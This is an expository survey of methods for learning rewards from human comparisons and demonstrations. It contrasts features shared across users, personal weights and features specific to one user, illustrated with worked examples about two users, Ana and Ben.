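# Shared and User-Specific Features in Learning Rewards from Human Feedback

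## Rewards, features and weights: where people can differ

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that assigns a number to a response or behaviour. Developers use one when people can recognise a good answer or good driving but nobody can write a formula for it. A learning algorithm then adjusts a language model or a robot's controller so that its outputs score higher. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

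The feedback usually comes from many people, and they disagree. Developers can pool all the answers and learn one scoring function, or they can learn one for each person and decide which parts everybody shares. Much of the work on this splits a reward into features, which measure aspects of a response such as its length or politeness, and weights, which set how much each aspect counts. Two people may notice the same aspects but weigh them differently, or they may notice different aspects, which requires a different kind of model.

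### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most common form of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which a user says which of two responses or behaviours is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. In some of the tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

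Turning such answers into numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

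P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two options have equal rewards, a person prefers each with probability 0.5. The probability of preferring the option with the higher reward is 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings also predicts who wins.

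Training uses the formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. For each comparison, the algorithm computes the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the model gave the winner a high probability and large when it gave the winner a low one. It then adjusts the reward function to lower the total loss. Unlikely choices change the rewards more than likely ones, because the slope of the loss is proportional to the probability the model gave the loser.

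The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change its result. The model also puts all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues illustrate this pattern with rock–paper–scissors.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. For example, given a record of a person driving, the algorithm searches for a reward function under which that driving would be a good choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models comparisons and demonstrations with one formula. In a comparison, the person chooses between two options they are shown. In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses among all the behaviours they could have produced. The probability of the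 behaviour they did produce is exp(β·r) for that behaviour divided by the sum of exp(β·r) over all possible behaviours, where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks high rewards. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

One demonstration can carry more information than one comparison. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world with a rug and a goal square. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstrated path to the goal also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, since the person could have gone elsewhere. However, the analyst must assume what other options the person had, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people cannot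 easily demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

### Linear rewards: Ana and Ben

Most of the designs in this field use a reward that is linear in its features:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the k feature values of a response x, and the weight vector w holds one number for each feature. A positive weight rewards the feature and a negative weight penalises it. The features can be arbitrarily complicated, but the reward must be a weighted sum of them.

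For example, responses might be scored on two features, brevity and formality, each between 0 and 1. Response A is short and casual, with φ(A) = (0.9, 0.2). Response B is longer and more formal, with φ(B) = (0.3, 0.8). Ana likes both qualities but gives brevity twice as much weight. Ben likes formality and finds short answers annoying.

| User | Weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of preferring A |
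|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | σ(0.6) = 0.65 |
| Ben | (−1, 2) | −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5 | −0.3 + 1.6 = 1.3 | σ(−1.8) = 0.14 |

Both the length and the direction of a weight vector affect how often a person chooses each option. If Ana's weights were (4, 2), she would still favor the same option in every pair, but she would choose A 77% of the time instead of 65%.

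The span of a feature set is the set of all reward functions that can be expressed by weighting its features. Ana's and Ben's reward functions are both in the span of brevity and formality. If Ben also liked jokes in his answers, no pair of weights on these two features would capture that preference, however many comparisons he made.

### From hand-coded to learned features

Early work took the features as given. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from observed optimal behaviour, and approximated the reward by a linear function when there were too many states to list. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a highway simulator with 15 hand-coded features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. One of the two researchers drove in five styles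 for two minutes each. The features were the same for every style, but the weights differed. A collision had a weight of −0.08 in the imitation of the "nice" style and +0.23 in the imitation of the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

Robotics kept this pattern for years. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a study in which researchers used comparisons to learn each user's weights for four driving features, such as speed and staying in lane. Choosing the features was the hard part. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues doubted that four features could distinguish one driver's style from another's. By then, Christiano and colleagues had trained neural networks to predict rewards in Atari games without hand-coded features. A reward model for text can still end in a weighted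 sum. In the one that Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used for *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a language model turns the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a final layer computes their weighted sum. These numbers serve as features, but they are learned in training and nobody has named them.

### What a single averaged reward costs

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a simple example in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* to argue for personal rewards. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Or it can give each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

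They turn this into a game in which a player picks one of two responses, a user is drawn at random, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the chosen response. Suppose z(h) is the probability that user h prefers the first response. A player who must pick before seeing the user can do no better than pick the response with more support overall, for an expected score of max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who sees the user first can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. In the 51/49 case, if users are certain of their preferences, the expected scores are 0.51 and 1.

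Ana and Ben are less extreme. If each is equally likely to turn up, A wins 39% of the time, so a player who doesn't know which user is present chooses B and scores 0.61. A player who does know gives A to Ana and B to Ben and scores 0.75. The second player scores higher only because Ana and Ben prefer different options. If both preferred B, one strongly and one barely, knowing the user wouldn't improve the score on this pair.

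In ordinary reward training, the developer is in the same position as the player who picks blind. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to many comparisons of A and B, half from each person, gives a gap of −0.43, which reproduces the pooled 39%. This gap represents a mild preference for B, which neither Ana nor Ben has. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains, in a discussion of model leaderboards, that the fit treats differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

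A single reward can also be a poor compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to mixed users ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to another drawn at random. This ranking can miss how much a preference matters to the users who hold it. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training suppresses the topic. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

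Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on this loss. They call the fitted reward that of a "mythical user" and study the ratio of the average utility that the best single policy could give the population to the average utility that the trained policy gives. Even with unlimited comparisons, this ratio is at least about β in the worst case, where β again measures how sharply choices follow utilities. When training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does, the ratio can grow exponentially in β. Because the benchmark is itself a single policy for everyone, the result is no direct argument for personal rewards. Nash learning from human feedback, another way of aggregating votes, reduces the worst-case ratio to about β/2 and still serves everyone the same policy. In Barreto and colleagues' game, by contrast, only knowledge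 of the user recovers what the blind player loses.

The argument against a single reward is mathematically sound, but its practical importance depends on how much a given group of users disagrees, which has to be measured. The evidence for such disagreement is weaker than the examples suggest. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more data to do equally well. In the 2018 driving study, the users' weights were very close to one another. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms to two large collections of real people's preferences between chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment, and found that these terms did not reliably improve prediction over the part of the reward common to all users. Their method did recover strong individual preferences that they had planted in artificial data, so it can detect some differences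 between users, but they do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that take another form.

### Four designs

The designs differ in what they share across users. In the table, φ stands for features shared by all users and ψᵤ for features specific to user u.

| Design | Reward for user u | Shared by all users | Particular to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | r(x) = w·φ(x) | features and weights | nothing |
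| Shared features, personal weights | rᵤ(x) = wᵤ·φ(x) | features | weights |
| Partly shared features | rᵤ(x) = wᵤ·φ(x) + vᵤ·ψᵤ(x) | some features | weights and some features |
| User-specific features | rᵤ(x) = vᵤ·ψᵤ(x) | no features | features and weights |

In the Ana and Ben table, the features are shared and the weights are personal. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls this the standard model in the literature on personalisation. Barreto and colleagues use it, as do Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Everyone's comparisons help to learn the features, so a new user only needs to give enough feedback to fit a short list of weights. The training data must record which rater gave each answer, though an anonymous label is enough.

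Some versions also split each weight vector into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. If the common part for Ana and Ben is their average, (0.5, 1.5), then Ana's deviation is (1.5, −0.5) and Ben's is (−1.5, 0.5). *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the idea to image generation, recommends this split when each user gives only a few comparisons, because the common part makes the personal estimates more stable. Eldagla and colleagues use the same split to examine the common part, the population direction, on its own.

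In a design with partly shared features, everyone's model includes brevity and formality, and Ben's gets an extra feature for jokes that nobody else's needs. Katz and colleagues did this for driving. They used four hand-coded features for all 15 participants and trained a small neural network on each participant's own answers to supply a fifth.

With fully user-specific features, Ben's model doesn't depend on what Ana notices. A developer can learn it from Ben's feedback alone, or write him a rubric, which is a list of written criteria that a language model uses to score each response.

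The boundary between shared and user-specific features is not sharp. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many shared features can turn into a set of independent reward models, one for each rater. With enough features, each rater can have a private group of them and a weight of zero on everyone else's. Whether a feature is shared therefore depends on whether more than one rater gives it a nonzero weight.

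### What to ask of each design

Designs differ in how much feedback they need, both from the whole group and from each new person. Park and colleagues describe the choice between a pooled and a personal model as a trade-off between bias and variance. A pooled model is biased wherever people differ, and a personal model rests on little data, so its estimates are noisy. Fitting two weights for Ben takes much less feedback than discovering from his answers alone that he responds to brevity and formality.

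Even unlimited comparisons would determine only some parts of a reward model. For instance, doubling a feature and halving its weight changes no prediction. Demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) note in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Two models can therefore predict Ben's choices equally well but give different accounts of what he cares about.

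The last is whether a person can interpret the result. Ben can confirm or dispute that a weight of −1 on brevity describes him, but he can't judge a weight of −1 on the 2,317th output of a neural network until somebody works out what that output measures.

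## Shared features with a weight vector for each user

Three research groups published nearly the same version of this design in 2025. In all three, one neural network computes the shared features φ(x), and user u's reward is wᵤ·φ(x). Barreto and colleagues call their version the reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF and the features "base reward functions". *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) names its version after low-rank reward modelling and calls the features a "reward basis".

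The idea comes from recommender systems. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, each cell holds how much that user would enjoy that film. Nobody has rated more than a few films, so most cells are empty. If everyone's taste depends on the same few features, the full table is close to the product of two much smaller ones, one with a few weights for each user and one with a few feature values for each film. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank.

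A table cannot have a column for every possible text, however. Bose and colleagues point out that language models use vocabularies of at least 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are at least 32,000 to the power of 2,048 possible texts of 2,048 tokens. A neural network therefore replaces the table of films and computes feature values for any text, including texts that nobody has judged.

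### Training on many raters at once

Each training record holds the rater's anonymous label, a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. Training fits the network and every rater's weights together by lowering one loss:

L = −Σ log σ(wᵤ·[φ(winner) − φ(loser)])

The sum runs over all comparisons, and wᵤ is the weight vector of the rater who made each comparison. This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a separate reward for each rater instead of a shared one.

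Each comparison changes both the user's weights and the shared network. Suppose Ana, whose weights are (2, 1), chooses the short, casual response A over the longer, more formal response B. The feature difference is (0.6, −0.6), and the model gave her choice a probability of 0.65. A training step makes that choice more likely by raising Ana's weight on brevity and lowering her weight on formality, in proportion to the feature difference. It also changes the network so that A scores higher on both features and B scores lower, in proportion to Ana's weights. Ben's choices change his own weights and the same network, so the network learns features that matter to more than one person.

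LoRe averages each rater's loss before adding it to the total, so someone who made 500 comparisons has no more influence than someone who made 50. PReF instead counts every comparison equally.

Two of the printed formulas contain slips. Barreto and colleagues' version of the loss leaves out σ, so it takes the logarithm of the reward gap itself, which is undefined when the gap is negative. PReF's formula for new users adds a penalty on large weights to a quantity that the method maximises, which would reward large weights rather than penalise them.

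Joint training may not find the best fit, because its loss is not convex. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. Joint training multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the features, which makes the loss non-convex. With one comparison and one feature, the loss depends on the product of the weight w and the feature difference d. If both are 2, the product is 4 and the loss is 0.02. The loss is the same if both are −2. Halfway between these two solutions, both are 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin flip. With many raters and features, some valleys are worse than others, so the result depends on where training starts.

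### Adapting to a new user

For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only a new weight vector, using the same loss on that user's comparisons. The feature differences are now known numbers, so the reward gap is linear in the weights. The fit is therefore a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Because −log σ is convex and its input is linear in the weights, the loss is convex in the weights, and gradient descent with small enough steps will approach the lowest possible loss from any starting point.

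Weights fitted to only a few answers can grow without limit. If Ben has answered fewer questions than there are features, some weight vector will usually predict all his answers correctly, and each doubling of that vector lowers the loss further. PReF prevents this growth by penalizing large weights, and LoRe by requiring the weights to sum to one, with none below zero.

Barreto and colleagues argue for keeping the personal part this small because learning the features takes a large dataset and a lot of computing power, while fitting one user's weights takes so little that it could happen locally. To test the design, they computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who either liked or disliked each property. The model did not receive these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. With ten answers from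 each new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of further choices correctly.

In the same test, Barreto and colleagues refitted the final layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater labels, to each user's ten answers. This did no better than using the model unchanged. They infer that features learned without rater labels miss the ways in which people differ. This is plausible, but the final layer also has many more weights than ten answers can determine, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Models that refitted a small neural network for each user also did poorly, probably because they had too little data.

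### Differences between the three versions

| | Reward-feature model | PReF | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computes the features | a language model with 2 billion parameters | a language model with 0.5 billion parameters | a linear map from 4,096 outputs of a frozen reward model |
| Weights | positive or negative | positive or negative, with a penalty on size | zero or positive, summing to one |
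| Number of features in the experiments | up to 128 | 6 or 8 | chosen between 2 and 50 |

LoRe has by far the fewest parameters to learn, about 51,000 with ten features and 1,000 raters. But its features can only be weighted sums of what an existing reward model already computes. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that add a small network or adjust the reward model's earlier layers, but they ran their experiments with the linear version.

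PReF improves training mainly by starting from a better point. It finds this point with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into patterns. Here, the table has a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, and each cell records that rater's choice between the two responses. Each pattern is a list of numbers for the raters multiplied by a list for the pairs, and the SVD orders the patterns by how much of the table they account for.

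For example, suppose a table records +1 when a rater chose the shorter response in a pair and −1 when they chose the longer one. If two raters always choose the shorter response and two always choose the longer one, a single pattern reproduces the whole table. The raters' numbers are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and every pair's number is 1.

PReF keeps the strongest patterns from the SVD, one for each feature it will learn. It uses each rater's numbers as that rater's starting weights and first trains the network to predict each pair's numbers from the text. It then trains the weights and the network together on the loss, because single choices are a noisy record of preferences. A rater who picks a response may favour it 55% or 99% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models from different random seeds and found that results varied much more without the SVD start, especially for new users.

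This starting point requires many raters to judge the same pairs, and most datasets of real preferences, including PRISM, lack that overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate PRISM's participants from their profiles and collected 50 simulated judgements for each pair, which still filled only about 3% of the table.

PReF penalises the squared size of the weights to address another instability. The comparisons do not determine the separate scales of the features and the weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that one or the other tended to grow large, which hurt the results. The penalty made training more consistent, but in principle it cannot settle the scale by itself, because shrinking the weights while enlarging the features would keep lowering the penalty. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying out the features and the user's weights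 into a single list of 4,096 numbers and penalising the size of that list, which does not depend on how the scale is split between features and weights.

### Choosing the next question

A new user's patience is limited, so PReF picks questions that should teach it the most. After each answer it refits the weights and looks for the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. Let d be a pair's feature difference, and let p be the probability that the current weights give to one of the two answers. PReF adds up the evidence from the questions already asked in a matrix:

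H = cI + Σ p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ

Here c is the strength of the penalty on weights and I is the identity matrix. A question with a predictable answer adds little to H, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The score of a candidate pair is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which is large when the pair differs in ways that earlier questions have not covered.

Suppose Ben has answered four questions about pairs that differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in formality, and the model gave each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. With c = 0.1, the entry in H for brevity is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the entry for formality is only 0.1. Another brevity question would score 1/√1.1 = 0.95, while a formality question would score 1/√0.1 = 3.16, so PReF would next show Ben a formal and a casual answer of the same length.

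The rule can also be used to generate new questions. The best direction for d is the one in which H contains the least evidence, and a language model can write two responses that differ along that direction. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen by the rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The score has a statistical justification because it is proportional to the largest error that the model's estimate of the reward gap could have, given a region that should contain the user's true weights. Computing the tightest known region exactly is infeasible, so PReF uses a looser one. The guarantee weakens exponentially as features are added, but this does not affect the ranking of candidate questions. A more practical weakness is that the size of the gap can be very uncertain even when the user's answer is predictable. If the gap lies somewhere between 3 and 7, for example,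 the model can still predict with confidence which response the user will choose.

### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe does not allow negative weights, so it cannot represent Ben's dislike of brevity with a weight of −1. It can still represent him if it learns a second feature that rewards length. Each user's weights must sum to one, so with only one feature, every user's weight is 1 and all users have the same reward.

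Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 artificial users, who each liked some qualities and disliked others. All of them judged responses from the same pool, and for 37% of the distinct pairs at least two users made opposite choices. With one feature, LoRe predicted new choices with an accuracy of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Their model, which allows negative weights, reached 0.89 with one feature. LoRe also reached 0.89 when given a second feature, because a feature and its opposite can together replace one feature whose weight can be positive or negative.

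The constraint therefore matters little once there are several features. With two signed features, each user's weights are a point in a plane, such as (2, 1) for Ana and (−1, 2) for Ben. A LoRe feature is also a point in this plane, and weights that are non-negative and sum to one can produce only the points between the features. Two features give a line segment and three give a triangle. A large enough triangle contains Ana, Ben and everyone else in the training data. In general, k + 1 features with these constrained weights can represent any group of users that k features with signed weights can.

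In this picture, LoRe's features are extreme users and everyone else is a blend of them. The weights are easy to read as shares of the blend, and a few odd answers cannot move the estimate for a new user very far. But a new user whose tastes are stronger than anyone's in training may lie outside the triangle, and LoRe can then represent them only by the best-fitting blend. Signed weights have no such boundary, so they need a penalty when data are scarce.

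### How many features to learn

If there are too few features, some users' preferences fall outside their span, but with too many, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater. With 100 raters and 100 features, for example, each feature could be one rater's complete reward function. Such a model fits the training data at least as well as any shared set of features would, but it is of little use for a new user, whose reward would have to be a weighted combination of the 100 raters' rewards, with 100 weights to fit.

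A developer therefore cannot use accuracy on the training data to choose the number of features. Bose and colleagues tried several numbers between 2 and 50 and kept the one that worked best on validation data. Held-out users give a better test of whether the features are shared than new choices by the raters in the training data, because separate models for each rater can also predict those choices.

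Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using the SVD as a shortcut for choosing the number of features. The strength of the SVD's patterns usually drops steeply at first and then levels off, and the bend in the curve suggests how many features the data support. On their extended version of PRISM, the bend came at about six. Accuracy also improved little beyond six features when each new user gave 40 answers, since each extra feature adds a weight to estimate from the same answers.

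Other experiments led to very different numbers of features. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, models with 32 or more features performed best when users disagreed, although only 13 properties determined the users' choices. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two features were enough and that adding more brought no noticeable gain.

A penalty can provide some of the protection against overfitting that comes from using few features. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their penalised model to real preferences with between 1 and 20 features, and its advantage over an ordinary reward model stayed about the same. LoRe got worse once it had more than one feature. It clearly overfitted, predicting 99.5% of its training comparisons correctly but only 61% of new ones.

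### Learned starting weights

Two methods from 2026 keep the shared features and change how a new user gets their weights. In the first, Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues learn the starting point for those weights. The starting point matters because they take only one gradient step for each user, which leaves the weights close to where they started. It would make no difference if logistic regression with a penalty ran to completion. The starting weights therefore serve as default preferences that a few answers can adjust.

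Training imitates the arrival of a new user. For each rater, the method sets aside 10% of the comparisons to play the part of the new user's few answers. An inner loop takes one step from the common starting weights w₀:

wᵤ = w₀ − α·(gradient of the loss on the few answers)

Here α is the step size. An outer loop then computes the loss of wᵤ, the weights after the step, on the rater's other comparisons, and updates both w₀ and the features to reduce it. The goal is a w₀ from which one step helps as many people as possible, which may not be the weights that fit the average person best.

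The outer loop also gives more influence to raters whom the model predicts badly. It multiplies each rater's loss by σ((loss − τ)/0.5), where τ is roughly the median loss. A rater whose loss is 0.5 above τ gets a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Without this weighting, training might neglect people with unusual tastes because they contribute little to the average loss. But when Cai and colleagues focused on the hardest 10% of raters, accuracy fell overall and did not improve for the users for whom the model was least accurate.

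The learned starting point accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. On PRISM, removing it lowered accuracy for held-out users from 64.9% to 63.1%. Removing the emphasis on difficult raters lowered accuracy to 64.5%, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Representing uncertainty about a user

A fitted weight vector doesn't indicate whether it was estimated from three answers or three hundred. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) represent each user with a Gaussian distribution in a learned space. Its centre is an estimate of the user's taste, and its width expresses how uncertain that estimate is.

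A neural network called an encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian, and the method multiplies these Gaussians together, so narrower ones count for more. In one dimension, a comparison with centre 0 and variance 1 and one with centre 1 and variance 0.25 combine into a Gaussian with centre 0.8 and variance 0.2. Each shared feature has its own Gaussian in the same space, and the user's weight on a feature is larger when that feature's Gaussian is closer to the user's combined Gaussian in centre and width. The result is still a single weight vector with positive entries that sum to one.

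The training loss also makes predictions more cautious when the features disagree. Let m be the weighted average of the gaps between two responses on each feature, and s² the weighted variance of those gaps. The probability of preferring the first response becomes

P = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

If a user weights two features equally and the gaps are 3 and −1, then m = 1 and s² = 4. The ordinary formula gives a probability of 0.73 and this one gives 0.65. On simulated users, replacing this loss with the ordinary one reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 92.6%.

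Both measures of uncertainty can be misleading. The user's Gaussian narrows with each new comparison, even if the answers contradict one another, because multiplying Gaussians always gives a narrower one. The variance s² depends on how the weights are spread over the features, so someone who has shown in hundreds of answers that they value two features equally gets the same cautious prediction as a newcomer with the same weights.

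The encoder also makes adaptation faster. It produces a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that search for them took 83 to 114 milliseconds in Lee and colleagues' tests, not counting the time the language model takes to process the comparisons. However, the method lacks the guarantee that comes with logistic regression. If the encoder assigns the wrong weights to an unusual user, nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

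### Steering a language model without retraining it

The simplest way to tailor responses to a user's weight vector is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one with the user's weights, and the user sees the response with the highest score.

Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses for each prompt, using weights fitted to 30 answers from each simulated user. Users preferred the response chosen with their own weights more often than the one chosen by a common reward model, and this advantage grew with the number of responses. The responses came from language models whose outputs were not in the training data, so the features generalized at least to those models.

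Best-of-n works even when the developer cannot access the language model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues personalised GPT-4o by asking it for many versions of an answer in different styles and using the user's weights to choose among them. But the system must generate n responses to deliver one, and it cannot deliver anything better than the best of them. For an open model, they used a method that steers the text towards higher reward as the model generates it.

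A third approach trains one language model for each feature in advance and blends them for each user. It relies on a known result about reward training that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible model under that penalty gives a response y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/T)

where p₀ is the starting model and T is the strength of the penalty. Because a user's reward is a weighted sum of features, the exponential splits into one factor for each feature. If pₖ is the model trained on feature k alone, the ideal model for user u is

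pᵤ(y) ∝ p₀(y)·∏ₖ (pₖ(y)/p₀(y))^wᵤₖ

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give response A or response B, the brevity model gives A 80% of the time, and the formality model gives A 20% of the time. With Ana's weights of (2, 1), the odds of A are 4² × ¼ = 4 to 1, so she gets A 80% of the time. With Ben's weights of (−1, 2), the odds are ¼ × (¼)² = 1 to 64, so he gets A less than 2% of the time. Any number of users can share the developer's two trained models. Bose and colleagues designed LoRe to work with methods of this kind, and because its weights sum to one, p₀ cancels out of the formula. The formula is exact for whole responses. Real systems write one token at a time, so they can only approximate it, and they must run all the models for every token.

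All these methods favour responses with high scores, even when the scores are mistakenly high. Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards may be especially vulnerable to this, because they are learned from a small and possibly narrow sample of one person's choices. They also note that their method does nothing to keep a user's reward within shared safety limits. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can easily add hand-written features to the linear formula for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. One way to set shared limits would be to give those features the same fixed weight for every user.

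## Features learned or written for one user

No weighted combination of brevity and formality can represent Ben's liking for jokes, so the reward model needs a feature specific to him. A developer can learn one from his comparisons, ask him about features directly, or describe his criteria in words and have a language model check each response against them. Comparing responses takes Ben the least effort, but his choices reveal little about his reasons.

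### Learning a feature from one person's comparisons

Katz and colleagues learned a personal feature for each of 15 licensed drivers, in addition to four hand-coded features for lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. Each driver compared 100 pairs of simulated trajectories for an automated car, then 75 test pairs that were the same for everyone.

An algorithm chose the 100 pairs separately for each driver. It kept a probability distribution over the driver's weights on the hand-coded features and updated it after every answer. For the next question, it picked two plausible weight vectors that were far apart and showed the best trajectory under each. An earlier method, which picked the most informative pairs, could produce unrealistic choices, such as one between a car that kept hitting another car and a car that left the road and drove backwards.

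The neural network that computed the fifth feature received the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The researchers trained the network and the weights on 70 of a driver's answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and kept the other 30 for validation. They ran this training 40 times from different starting points and used the five versions that best predicted the validation answers.

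The learned feature raised accuracy on the test pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2 and 21 percentage points. With 75 test pairs, the smallest gain is one or two more correct predictions and the largest is about 16. Drivers whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted well gained least. User 3, the only driver with no gain, had started with the highest accuracy. Some of the smallest gains may be due to chance, but gains for 14 of 15 drivers are hard to explain by chance.

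Katz and colleagues also picked the best of 10,000 trajectories under each reward to see what driving it would produce. With the hand-coded features alone, the chosen trajectories were almost identical, except that user 13's began in reverse. This user had often preferred cars that drove backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories differed visibly between users, and all but user 3's were safe.

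These differences are weaker evidence of personal taste than the gains in accuracy are. The network has about 600 parameters, far more than 70 answers can determine, so two drivers' networks could differ by chance. For User 3, the extra feature improved none of the predictions and made the driving worse, which illustrates the danger of overfitting.

The study's results are good evidence that four hand-coded features were too few, but not that each driver needed a different fifth one. Most drivers' networks responded to some mixture of speed, heading and closeness to the other car, so a single network trained on all 15 drivers' answers, with a separate weight for each driver, might have produced much of the same improvement. Katz and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

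Another problem is that the learned feature merged several concerns. For user 1, it peaked when the car drove straight ahead, and it fell near the other car and outside the lanes. It was highest just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to keep up with traffic. Because one weight covers all of this, making the car more cautious near others also changes how it treats lanes and heading. Learning more features did not separate these concerns, because the additional ones were redundant.

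The choice of inputs also limits what such a feature can capture. User 1's network received only the distance to the other car, so it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, they found that this driver preferred to be in front.

### Asking which feature mattered

Suppose Ana chooses the short, casual response A over the longer, more formal response B. Her weights of (2, 1) put A ahead by 0.6. Weights of (0, −1), which describe someone who dislikes formality and doesn't care about length, would also put A ahead by 0.6. Asking Ana to compare A and B again would never show which weights are hers, but her reason for choosing A could.

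Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a feature query, which asks the user to name the feature most responsible for their choice. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the gap in reward:

P(user names feature f) = exp(β·|w_f·d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β·|wᵢ·dᵢ|)

Here d_f is the difference between the two options on feature f, and β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. (The main formula in the paper keeps the sign of the weight, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. The formula used there to estimate β from real answers takes the absolute value, as here.)

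With β = 2.5, the value in most of the paper's simulations, someone with Ana's weights would name brevity 82% of the time, compared with 18% for someone with weights of (0, −1). The algorithm starts with a probability for every candidate weight vector and multiplies it by the probability of the user's choice and the probability of the feature they named. If these two candidates were equally likely before Ana named brevity, her true weights are about 4.5 times as likely as (0, −1) afterward.

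In simulations with seven driving features, adding feature queries brought the learned weights closer to the true ones for the same number of questions. Basu and colleagues also tested the method on ten students, who answered 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without. The students then compared the driving produced by each learned reward in ten new situations, and chose the version learned with feature queries 74% of the time. The comparison slightly favors feature queries, because a question with a feature query collects two answers instead of one.

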